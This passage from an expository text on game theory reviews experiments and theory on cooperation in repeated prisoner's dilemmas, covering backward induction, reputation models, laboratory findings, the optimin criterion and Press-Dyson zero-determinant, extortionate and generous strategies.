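*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated both thresholds for each combination, since they differ with the payoffs. In most of these experiments people played a series of repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game.

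| Game in the series | Below the equilibrium threshold | Above it | Below the risk-dominance threshold | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| **Seventh** | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| **Fifteenth** | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

The continuation probability affects cooperation more as players gain experience with repeated games. Experiments in 1978 and 1983 had found only a weak link between the two, but their participants played just one repeated game with each set of conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, with the payoffs of the 1978 study, raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 would increase first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first repeated game and 61 points in the fifteenth.

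The table cannot show which threshold matters more, because most games above one are also above the other. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) separates the cases using 161 sessions from 17 papers. People cooperated 10.5 per cent of the time in games below the equilibrium threshold, 18.6 per cent in games between the two thresholds and 53.6 per cent in games above the risk-dominance threshold. People therefore cooperate only slightly more when a game passes the equilibrium threshold alone, and cooperation becomes common only when it is worthwhile for someone who thinks there is an even chance that the other player will always defect.

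Even then, cooperation is not certain. Above the risk-dominance threshold, Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where cooperating was the better choice even with a small chance of meeting a cooperative partner. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that first-round cooperation rose with experience when *d* was more than 0.15 above the threshold, but stayed at about 50 per cent when *d* was less than 0.15 above it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this uncertain range is from 0.6 to 0.75. For groups in this range, their model of how people learn from past games predicts, with 90 per cent probability, a cooperation rate anywhere from 0 to 79 per cent, even after 10,000 games.

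Early experience can move a group toward cooperation or defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, although they would probably not meet that partner again. This fits the idea that people use each partner to estimate how many others will cooperate. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) asked players what they expected the other to do and found their answers generally accurate, though somewhat pessimistic early in games without a known end.

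People use simple strategies. Always defecting, grim and tit for tat together accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 experimental conditions where researchers had identified strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common, even though it recovers quickly from mistakes.

#### Tests that change the doubt itself

All this evidence comes from comparing games that differ in payoffs or length. If doubt about the other player holds cooperation back, changing that doubt directly should also change behaviour. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) varied that doubt by changing the number of players. In their two-player game, with *d* at 0.75, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the other player is at least 33 per cent likely to play grim. The earlier data predicted 50 per cent first-round cooperation, and experienced players cooperated 50.3 per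 cent of the time.

In the four-player version, cooperators got the higher payoff only if all four cooperated. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player who judges the other three separately must then think each of them at least 69 per cent likely to play grim, since 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.33. First-round cooperation fell to 3.5 per cent. When Boczoń and colleagues also cut the gain from defecting from $9 to $1, the required probability for each player returned to 33 per cent, and cooperation after the first round was about the same as in the two-player game. The method predicted first-round choices less well in larger groups.

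They also let players exchange messages before the game. Under the same conditions, this raised first-round cooperation from less than 1 per cent to 95 per cent, and 80 per cent of choices in later rounds were cooperative. The risk-dominance threshold is a poor guide when players can talk, because talking removes much of the doubt it measures. In 2024 Andres proposed a different threshold for games with communication. In laboratory tests, cooperation matched its predictions where they differed from those of the two standard thresholds.

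In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed doubt about the partner by having participants play against a computer that they knew used grim. With the payoffs they used, a player should cooperate in every round if *d* is above 0.5 and defect in every round if it is below. Among students in the first version, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent when *d* was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Cooperation responds much less sharply to *d* when people play each other, so doubt about the partner explains part of the failure to cooperate.

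Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants, depending on the group, made the right choice in every round of every game. Between 40 and 54 per cent cooperated at least once after they had defected in the same game, which can only lose points against a computer that keeps defecting once the player has defected. Others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although the chance of the game ending was the same in every round. Players did this more often as they gained experience.

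## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

Some of Duffy and colleagues' participants defected in a round they guessed would be the last. When both players know which round is the last, this knowledge can undo cooperation all the way back to the first round. Suppose Rowena and Colin know they will play exactly 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. By cooperating throughout, they would earn 300 points each. If both are rational and have complete confidence in each other's rationality, they defect in every round and earn 100 each, which is the security level.

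### The argument from the last round

In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so defecting is dominant and both players defect whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round 99. Cooperating then can't bring about cooperation in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. This reasoning, called backward induction, shows that defection in every round is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

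Each step back requires more confidence in the other player. In round 100, Rowena only has to be rational herself. In round 99, she also has to know that Colin is rational; otherwise she might hope that he will reward her in the last round. In round 98, she has to know that Colin knows that she is rational. By round 1, the argument requires 99 nested levels of this knowledge.

Cooperation doesn't occur in any other Nash equilibrium either. Suppose it did, and take the last round in which either player might cooperate. In every later round, both defect and earn 1 point. The player who might cooperate could defect from that round on instead. This would gain at least 1 point in that round and lose nothing later, because defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round. That player's strategy is therefore not a best reply, so the players were not in equilibrium.

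### Whether cooperation refutes the argument

Backward induction depends on what the players would do after moves that, if the argument is right, they never make. Suppose Rowena cooperates in round 1. Colin had assumed that she was rational, that she knew he was, and so on, and had concluded that she would defect. Since she didn't, at least one of his assumptions is false, and he has no obvious reason to keep using them to predict the next 99 rounds. If Rowena can foresee that he won't know what to expect, she may have a reason to cooperate.

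The game theorist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction on these lines in 1987, and Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden applied the objection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1989. Looking back on the debate in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore considered it generally accepted that rational players will not necessarily return to the path backward induction predicts once someone has departed from it. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that the problem comes from common knowledge of rationality, which makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point of play. However, backward induction does not need common knowledge. For 100 rounds, 99 levels of mutual knowledge of rationality are enough.

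In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The proof assumes that players would act rationally even at points they know the game will not reach. Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality need not lead to that outcome. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016), Halpern showed that both proofs are correct because they interpret rationality at unreached points differently.

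Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, later avoided the dispute for one well-known game. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing makes the total payoff larger, but each player would rather stop now than have the other stop at the next turn. Aumann assumed only that the players have common knowledge that they will choose rationally at the turns they actually reach. Suppose the last turn they could reach comes after the first. The player who moves just before it knows that the other will stop there, and so does better by stopping first. The later turn is then never reached, which contradicts the supposition, so the first player must stop immediately.

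The repeated prisoner's dilemma is not a game of perfect information, because the players move at the same time in each round, but the same reasoning works. In the last round in which either player could cooperate, that player knows that both will defect afterwards, and so would earn more by defecting from that round on. Rational players with this common knowledge therefore never cooperate. If Rowena does cooperate in round 1, the players did not have this common knowledge. The proof then doesn't help Colin decide what to do next, and he has to judge what kind of player would cooperate in round 1.

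### A chance of one in 197

Even a small chance that Colin will play tit for tat is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for Rowena. Suppose he plays tit for tat with probability *p* and otherwise always defects, and she chooses between the same two strategies. The table gives her total payoff over 100 rounds.

| Rowena's strategy | Colin plays tit for tat | Colin always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 300 | 99 |
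| **Always defect** | 104 | 100 |

Tit for tat earns more on average when

$$300p+99(1-p)\;>\;104p+100(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{197}.$$

Rowena should therefore play tit for tat if the chance that Colin does so is above about 0.5 per cent. At *p* = 5 per cent, tit for tat averages 109 points and always defecting averages 100.2. She could do slightly better by defecting in round 100, which raises her score against tit for tat from 300 to 302 and lowers the threshold to 1/199.

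Over *N* rounds, the threshold is 1/(2*N* − 3). Adding rounds raises what Rowena can gain from a cooperative partner, but she still risks only one point by playing tit for tat.

| Number of rounds | Chance of a tit-for-tat partner needed, % |
|---|---|
| **2** | 100 |
| **3** | 33 |
| **4** | 20 |
| **10** | 5.9 |
| **100** | 0.5 |

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) uses the same calculation, with grim in place of tit for tat, to measure how favourable a game is to cooperation.

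Doubt about Colin's rationality makes cooperation worthwhile for Rowena only if he might reward cooperation and punish defection. If instead he might cooperate in every round whatever she does, she should always defect, because that earns 500 points against such a partner rather than 300.

The calculation also assumes that Colin always defects if he doesn't play tit for tat. But if he is rational, he can work out that Rowena will start by cooperating, and he may then have a better plan than always defecting.

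### Rational players who imitate tit for tat

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) worked out what rational players do in this situation. In their main model, Colin thinks there is a small probability δ (delta) that Rowena can only play tit for tat. Otherwise she is rational, and she knows which type she is. Their solution is a sequential equilibrium, in which every choice is the best one given the player's current beliefs, and players update those beliefs by the rules of probability as they watch each other play.

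The argument shows why a rational Rowena would copy tit for tat. The amounts below are points in excess of the 1 point per round that a player gets from mutual defection, and *n* is the number of rounds left.

- If Rowena ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, both know that she is rational. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and she earns nothing extra from it.
- Colin can cooperate until Rowena defects and then defect for ever. This earns him 2 extra points a round if she plays tit for tat, and loses him at most 1 point if she is rational. On average he gains at least 2δ*n* − 1. If he has just defected, he must first sit through her retaliation, and he then gains at least 2δ(*n* − 1) − 2.
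- If a rational Rowena copies tit for tat, her total stays within 5 points of Colin's, so she gains at least 2δ(*n* − 1) − 7.
- Now suppose Colin has just cooperated. If Rowena defects, she gains at most 4 points at once and nothing later. If she cooperates, she loses at most 1 point at once and then gains at least 2δ(*n* − 2) − 7 over the remaining rounds. Cooperating is better if *n* is above 6/δ + 2.

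When δ is 10 per cent, a rational Rowena is certain to play tit for tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. When δ is 1 per cent, the threshold is 602 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she plays tit for tat for at least the first 398.

During this phase Colin can't tell whether Rowena is choosing to copy tit for tat or can't do anything else. It makes no difference to him, because either way she retaliates each time he defects, and he ends up with less than if he had cooperated. This limits how often he will defect. Converted to these payoffs, Kreps and colleagues' bound is that the number of rounds in which either player defects is at most 32/δ + 10, however long the game lasts. With δ at 10 per cent that is 330 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds both players cooperate at least 96.7 per cent of the time.

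A bound of 330 rules out nothing in a game of 100 rounds. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose, and give an example where they would expect defection only in the last round even though the bound allows more. The result is therefore strong for very long games, but it doesn't establish how much cooperation to expect in games of the length people play in laboratories.

#### Doubts about doubts

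Cooperation can survive even if Colin knows for certain that Rowena is rational, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit for tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he acts as if deceived because he also earns more that way. Cooperation can also survive if she knows that he knows, as long as he isn't sure that she knows this, and Kreps and colleagues extend the result to any number of further layers of knowledge about what the other player knows. Only common knowledge that Rowena is not a tit-for-tat player brings back defection in every round.

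*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that players can also cooperate in equilibrium when the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge.

Kreps and colleagues also asked whether cooperation requires a player who can only play tit for tat. In their second model, each player thinks the other might be friendly, meaning that they prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. This can also support cooperation until the last few rounds, but the result is weaker. Both players must have this doubt, whereas in the first model Colin's alone was enough. Defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, so cooperation depends on each player expecting the other to cooperate.

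### Tests of the imitation theory

The most direct test of the theory is to vary people's chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player. Andreoni and Miller (1993) did this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by sometimes replacing the partner with a computer that played tit for tat. Each participant made 200 choices under one of four conditions, described in the online appendix to Embrey and colleagues' paper. Partners played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner throughout each game. Strangers played 200 single rounds. The other two groups played the same ten-round games as the Partners, but with a 50 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of facing the computer.

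Participants with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer cooperated most, and Strangers least. The Partners and the 0.1 per cent group were in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end, participants in every group except the Strangers cooperated more than 60 per cent of the time in the first round of a game, more than half the time for at least six rounds, and less than 10 per cent of the time in the last round. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

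With these payoffs, grim earns more than always defecting if the chance of a grim partner is above about 15 per cent. The 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer is well above this threshold, but the 0.1 per cent chance is far below it. Yet the 0.1 per cent group cooperated a good deal, so its members probably already believed that some people would return cooperation. This belief was reasonable, since strangers still cooperated some of the time after 200 rounds, even though they had no reputation to protect. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are altruistic.

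#### Cooperation that lasts too long

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, looked at how individual pairs played. A player received 800 points for mutual cooperation, 350 for mutual defection, 1,000 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Each point gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1, so a player who wanted money would maximise expected points, whatever their attitude to risk. Forty people played 20 single games each, with the order of opponents arranged so that no choice could influence a later opponent. Thirty others played a series of single games and then two ten-round games, each with a different partner.

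In the last ten single games, players cooperated 22 per cent of the time. In the ten-round games, they cooperated 52 per cent of the time with the first partner and 57 per cent with the second. The theory of Kreps and colleagues can explain the increase but not the 22 per cent, since a rational player should never cooperate in a single game.

Cooper and colleagues estimated from the single games that about one person in eight was an altruist. In their ten-round game, a selfish player who expects other selfish players to defect should still start by cooperating if more than 8 per cent of people are altruists who return cooperation. The estimated share was above that threshold, so imitating altruists was apparently worthwhile.

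The details fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that once a player has defected, both defect until the end, and that nobody cooperates in the last round. Only 3 of the 30 pairs met both conditions, and 14 of the 60 last-round choices were to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium in which selfish players stop cooperating at random times, so that those still cooperating seem increasingly likely to be altruists. In this equilibrium, cooperation starts at almost 70 per cent and falls below 10 per cent by round 5. In the experiment, it stayed above 50 per cent through round 9.

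The count of pairs is a strict test, because a single slip by either player made the pair fail. The timing is stronger evidence against this version of the theory. Players cooperated for longer than it predicts, and the difference is too large and systematic for occasional slips to explain.

Later experiments also found behaviour that the theory doesn't explain. Cox and co-authors (2015) had players move in turn and showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have removed some of the doubt on which imitation depends, but cooperation rose. Kagel and McGee (2016) recorded the discussions of two-person teams as they played. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be planning the same.

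### How cooperation unravels with experience

If people learn backward induction by playing, they should defect earlier as they gain experience. Selten and Stoecker (1986) found this over 25 ten-round games. The average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. Andreoni and Miller found the reverse. Among their Partners and the 50 per cent group, the first defection in a pair came on average before round 2 in the first game and after round 5 in the last.

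Embrey and colleagues reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one at New York University to find out why the earlier results conflicted. Participants played 20 or 30 games, changing partners after each. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, defecting on a cooperator paid 63 and cooperating with a defector paid 22. In the "difficult" version, these payoffs were 87 and 5. In each version, games lasted four rounds for some participants and eight for others.

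The second column of the table gives the probability of meeting a grim partner at which playing grim earns the same as always defecting. The other columns give cooperation rates.

| Game | Chance of a grim partner needed, % | First round, games 1–15, % | First round, games 16–30, % | Last round, games 1–15, % | Last round, games 16–30, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 100 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
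| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 41 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

Researchers had often assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they struggle to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs to test this. The difficult eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction as the easy four-round game, but cooperating is worth the same risk in both, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. Length seems to matter mainly because it raises the value of finding a cooperative partner, as in the 1/197 calculation.

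#### Learning two things at once

At first many people switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, most settled on a threshold strategy, which means cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on, or sooner if the other player defects first. In the easy eight-round game, 57 per cent of play fitted such a strategy the first time people played it and 89 per cent the last time. Cooperation in early rounds rose as people stopped defecting haphazardly.

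Players also learned to defect sooner. The best reply to someone who will defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, and the best reply to that is to defect from round 5. This is backward induction by trial and error. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding round 1, moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Cooperation can therefore rise or fall in a short experiment, depending on which kind of learning is faster with that experiment's payoffs and length. So Selten and Stoecker could have been right about their participants, and Andreoni and Miller about theirs.

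To see where this process leads, Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each participant and simulated many more games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round game, simulated players still cooperated in early rounds after 1,000 games, though the rate was slowly declining. Removing the most cooperative participants from the simulation sped up the decline only a little, so genuine cooperators are at best part of the reason cooperation lasts.

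They had a bigger role in a longer experiment. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation In The Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for several days, as in the shorter experiments, then stopped moving after about a week. About 40 per cent of players were "resilient cooperators", who never defected first even when this cost them a significant amount. That is far more than the 0.5 per cent needed over 100 rounds, or 5.9 per cent over ten, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

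### Judging an agreement by its worst outcome

Ismail's optimin criterion gives players a reason to cooperate even if neither doubts that the other is rational. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) starts from a tacit agreement, a pair of strategies that the players could settle on but not enforce. The agreement's value to a player is the lowest payoff that player could get if the other either keeps to it or gains by departing from it. An agreement satisfies the criterion if no other agreement has a higher value for one player without having a lower value for the other.

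In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agreement that both cooperate is worth 0 to each player, because the other gains by defecting. An agreement that one cooperates and the other defects is worth 0 to the cooperator and 1 to the defector. An agreement that both defect is worth 1 to each, because neither can gain by cooperating instead. The criterion therefore selects mutual defection, as maximin and Nash equilibrium do.

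Suppose Rowena and Colin agree to play tit for tat for 100 rounds, which would pay each of them 300. If Colin always defected instead, he would earn only 104. He could earn 302 by defecting only in the last round, but Rowena would still have 297 points from the first 99 rounds. Ismail (2023), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, uses this calculation to show that the agreement is worth nearly three times the 100 points that each player gets in equilibrium.

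The figure of 297 is slightly too high. Colin can also defect in round 98, cooperate in round 99 and defect in round 100. He then earns 301, which is more than 300, and Rowena gets 296. If he can choose at random among departures, he can lower her average almost to 295, but no further, because nobody finishes more than 5 points ahead of a tit-for-tat player. If players cannot randomise, an agreement to play grim is worth 297, so tit for tat narrowly fails the criterion. If they can, both agreements are worth 295. These corrections do not affect the comparison with 100.

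The same reasoning gives a rule for other payoffs and lengths. Over *N* rounds, an agreement to play tit for tat pays *NR*, and a profitable departure can cost a player at most T − S of this. An agreement to defect is worth *NP*. Tit for tat is therefore the better of the two when

$$N(R-P)\;>\;T-S.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this holds for three rounds or more. Of Embrey and colleagues' four games, it fails only in the difficult four-round game, where 4 × 12 is 48 and T − S is 82, and where participants cooperated least.

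Ismail proves that for every Nash equilibrium, some agreement satisfies the criterion and is worth at least as much to every player. Nobody can profit by departing from an equilibrium, so its value to each player is its payoff. If the equilibrium doesn't satisfy the criterion, some other agreement must have a better worst case.

#### Limits of the criterion

The criterion measures how much a player can lose by keeping an agreement, but gives no reason to keep one when breaking it would earn more points. Rowena and Colin can each gain 2 points by defecting in round 100. If both expect this, each can gain by defecting in round 99, and so on by backward induction. Ismail's agreement is stable only if players don't bother to pursue such small gains, here less than 1 per cent of the total. Roy Radner developed this idea in 1986 with equilibria in which players accept payoffs close to the best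 possible.

The criterion also protects players only against opponents who don't hurt themselves, but some people do hurt themselves, as Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn's B players showed. Tit for tat happens to limit the damage such opponents can do, but the criterion would also allow a riskier strategy if only those opponents made it risky.

The criterion also does not allow for learning. The recommended play is the same in the first game as in the thirtieth, whereas Embrey and colleagues' participants defected earlier as they played more games. Ismail doubts that any single way of reasoning can account for how people behave, and points out that in two-player zero-sum games the criterion adds nothing to maximin and Nash equilibrium.

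## Strategies that fix the relation between the two players' scores

A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind. If the game has no last round, the two players' average scores per round are therefore equal in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit for tat belongs to a large family of strategies that let one player force a straight-line relation between the two averages, including relations that make the scores very unequal.

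William Press, a computer scientist, found the first of these strategies by accident while searching for stable pairs of strategies. He describes this in an online discussion, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012). His search program kept crashing because it relied on a player's strategy always affecting that player's own score. The crashes occurred at points that all lay on one plane. Press showed this to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general formula a day later.

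### The determinant argument

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. Rowena's consists of four probabilities of cooperating:

- *p*₁ after both players cooperated
- *p*₂ after she cooperated and Colin defected
- *p*₃ after she defected and Colin cooperated
- *p*₄ after both defected

Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and always defecting is (0, 0, 0, 0). Colin has his own four probabilities, *q*₁ to *q*₄, listed from his point of view.

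These eight numbers determine the probability of each outcome in the next round, given the outcome of this one. For example, if only Rowena cooperated in this round, both players cooperate in the next with probability *p*₂*q*₃. These probabilities form a four-by-four table, with a row for each outcome of this round and a column for each outcome of the next. The table determines the long-run shares of rounds, *v*₁ to *v*₄, that end in each outcome.

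A determinant is a number calculated from a square table. Press and Dyson subtract 1 from each entry on the table's diagonal and replace the last column with any four numbers *f*₁ to *f*₄, one per outcome. By a standard rule of algebra, the determinant of the new table is proportional to *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + *f*₃*v*₃ + *f*₄*v*₄, the long-run average of *f*.

Adding one column to another does not change a determinant. The first column holds the chances that both cooperate, and the second the chances that only Rowena does. Their sum is the chance that Rowena cooperates, which doesn't depend on Colin. Adding the first column to the second and third gives

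$$\det\begin{pmatrix} p_1q_1-1 & p_1-1 & q_1-1 & f_1\\ p_2q_3 & p_2-1 & q_3 & f_2\\ p_3q_2 & p_3 & q_2-1 & f_3\\ p_4q_4 & p_4 & q_4 & f_4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A determinant is zero when one column is a multiple of another. Rowena alone controls the second column, so if she makes it a multiple of *f*, the average of *f* is zero whatever Colin does. If *f* is a combination of the two players' payoffs, she forces a relation between their scores. Press and Dyson therefore called such strategies zero-determinant strategies.

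A shorter proof explains why this works. The second column is the change in Rowena's chance of cooperating from one round to the next, counting her earlier chance as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. Because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, these changes average zero over a long game. If each change is proportional to some quantity, that quantity averages zero too. Akin (2012) gives this proof in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund. The proof holds whatever Colin does, even if he remembers the whole game or changes his strategy every round.

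### Holding the opponent's score at 2

Suppose Rowena plays (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3).

| Who cooperated | Rowena's chance of cooperating next | Change in that chance | Colin's payoff minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| **Only Rowena** | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| **Only Colin** | 2/3 | 2/3 | −2 |
| **Neither** | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |

Every change is minus one third of the number in the last column. The changes average zero, so Colin averages exactly 2 points a round. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, shows that the control also works in games of limited length. Colin's expected total stays within 3 points of twice the number of rounds, so over 100 rounds it is between 197 and 203. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described strategies that fix the opponent's score, called equalizers, in 1997, but not the wider family they belong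 to.

Fixing Colin's score does not fix Rowena's. Over many rounds, the players' average scores are a weighted average of the four possible results, which are (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1) with Rowena's payoff first, so the possible pairs fill a four-sided figure with these corners. When Colin's score is 2, Rowena's can be anything from 0.75, if he always defects, to 3.67, if he always cooperates. Colin has no reason to prefer either, since he scores 2 both ways. Rowena is therefore guaranteed only 0.75, which is 0.25 below her security level of 1. In Harsanyi's unprofitable game, too, the mix that leaves Column indifferent gives Row no protection.

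Rowena can fix Colin's score at any level from 1 to 3, but she cannot fix her own. Her chance of cooperating cannot rise after she cooperates or fall after she defects, so the straight line relating the change in that chance to a player's payoff must be at or below zero after she cooperates and at or above zero after she defects. Colin's payoff is 3 or 5 when she has cooperated and 0 or 1 when she has defected, so a falling line that crosses zero anywhere from 1 to 3 meets these conditions. Her own payoff is 0 or 3 when she has cooperated and 1 or 5 when she has defected. A line that is not above zero at 0 and 3 cannot be above zero at 1, and it must not be below zero there either, so it is zero everywhere. Rowena would then repeat her first move forever, which does not fix her score.

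Press suggested that two players who both know about equalizers could make a treaty. Each sets the other's score to 3, and if one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither player can affect their own score, so neither gains anything directly by keeping or breaking the treaty. A player who keeps holding the other's score at 3 is guaranteed only 0.5.

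### Taking three times the surplus

Now let Rowena play (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Call the amount by which a payoff exceeds 1 the surplus.

| Who cooperated | Rowena's surplus | Colin's surplus | Rowena's surplus minus three times Colin's | Change in her chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 |
| **Only Rowena** | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 |
| **Only Colin** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
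| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the previous column divided by 26, so Rowena's surplus is on average three times Colin's. Press and Dyson call such strategies extortionate, and the multiple, here 3, is the extortion factor.

Extortion guarantees Rowena her security level, an average of 1 point per round, against any opponent. The players' payoffs add up to 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so their averages add up to at least 2. If Rowena's average were below 1, her surplus would be negative, and so would Colin's, since it is a third of hers. Both averages would then be below 1, which is impossible. If she defects in the first round, then by the same reasoning her expected total over *N* rounds is at least *N*, which is the full security level and one point more than tit for tat guarantees.

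The guarantee depends on the payoffs, as tit for tat's does. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) points out that when T + S is less than 2P, both players can average less than P, and an extortionate player can then score less than the other player.

### What extortion asks of the opponent

Always defecting also guarantees 1 and is simpler, so the reason to extort is to earn more than 1. Rowena can do that only if Colin sometimes cooperates. The more he earns, the more she earns, and his best reply is to cooperate in every round. The table gives the long-run averages if he does.

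| Extortion factor | Rowena | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| **1 (equal scores)** | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| **3** | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| **5** | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| **No limit** | 4.33 | 1 |

The larger the factor Rowena demands, the less Colin loses by always defecting instead of always cooperating. At a factor of 3, he would lose 0.91 points a round and she would lose 2.73.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent, one of which adjusts his strategy in whatever direction raises his score. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, every opponent of this kind ended up cooperating fully, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. Rowena can then leave her strategy running.

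The other kind of player realises that Rowena may change her strategy in response to his. For him the game resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He may refuse to cooperate now in the hope of a fairer offer later. If her strategy is fixed, he is only hurting himself. If she responds to his play, her best course may be to give way. Extortion therefore relies on Colin wanting points and believing that Rowena won't change her strategy.

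Extortion can do badly against an opponent who is equally firm. If Colin also demands three times Rowena's surplus, each surplus must be three times the other, so both are zero and each player averages 1 point a round. The same happens if Colin plays tit for tat, because the two scores must then be equal. Rowena would average 3 points a round against tit for tat if she cooperated instead.

Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies against which an extortionist scores less by being greedier. They call such strategies "unbending", and generous strategies are among them.

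### Generous strategies

An extortionate strategy fixes how the players share what they earn above P, while a generous strategy fixes how they share the shortfall from R. *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kuhn, 2019) lists a generous strategy called GEN-2, with probabilities (1, 9/16, 1/2, 1/8). Its user always falls short of R = 3 by twice as much as the opponent does. The opponent can reach 3 only by letting the user reach 3 too, so neither gains by exploiting the other.

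These types fit a single formula, which *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) gives for the endless game. A player can choose a baseline κ (kappa) from P to R and a factor χ (chi) of at least 1, and enforce

$$\kappa-\text{own average}=\chi\,(\kappa-\text{opponent's average}).$$

If χ is above 1, the strategy is extortionate when κ is P and generous when κ is R. If χ is 1, the two players' scores are equal, as with tit for tat. As χ grows without limit, the opponent's score approaches κ, as with an equalizer.

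The table compares four strategies by their long-run averages in a game without mistakes.

| Rowena's strategy | Guarantee | If Colin maximises his own score: Rowena, Colin | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equalizer at 2** | 0.75 | 0.75 to 3.67, 2 | 2 |
| **Extortion, factor 3** | 1 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1 |
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| **GEN-2** | 0.78 | 3, 3 | 3 |

GEN-2 gives up 0.22 points of the guarantee, but two GEN-2 players return to cooperation after a mistake, unlike two tit-for-tat players.

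### Extortion and generosity in populations

When an extortionist with a factor of 3 meets a GEN-2 player, the two relations together fix the scores at 2.2 for the extortionist and 1.4 for the GEN-2 player. But in a large population of GEN-2 players, who score 3 against each other, a lone extortionist does worse than the rest. In a population of extortionists, who score 1 against each other, a lone GEN-2 player scores 1.4 and does better than the rest.

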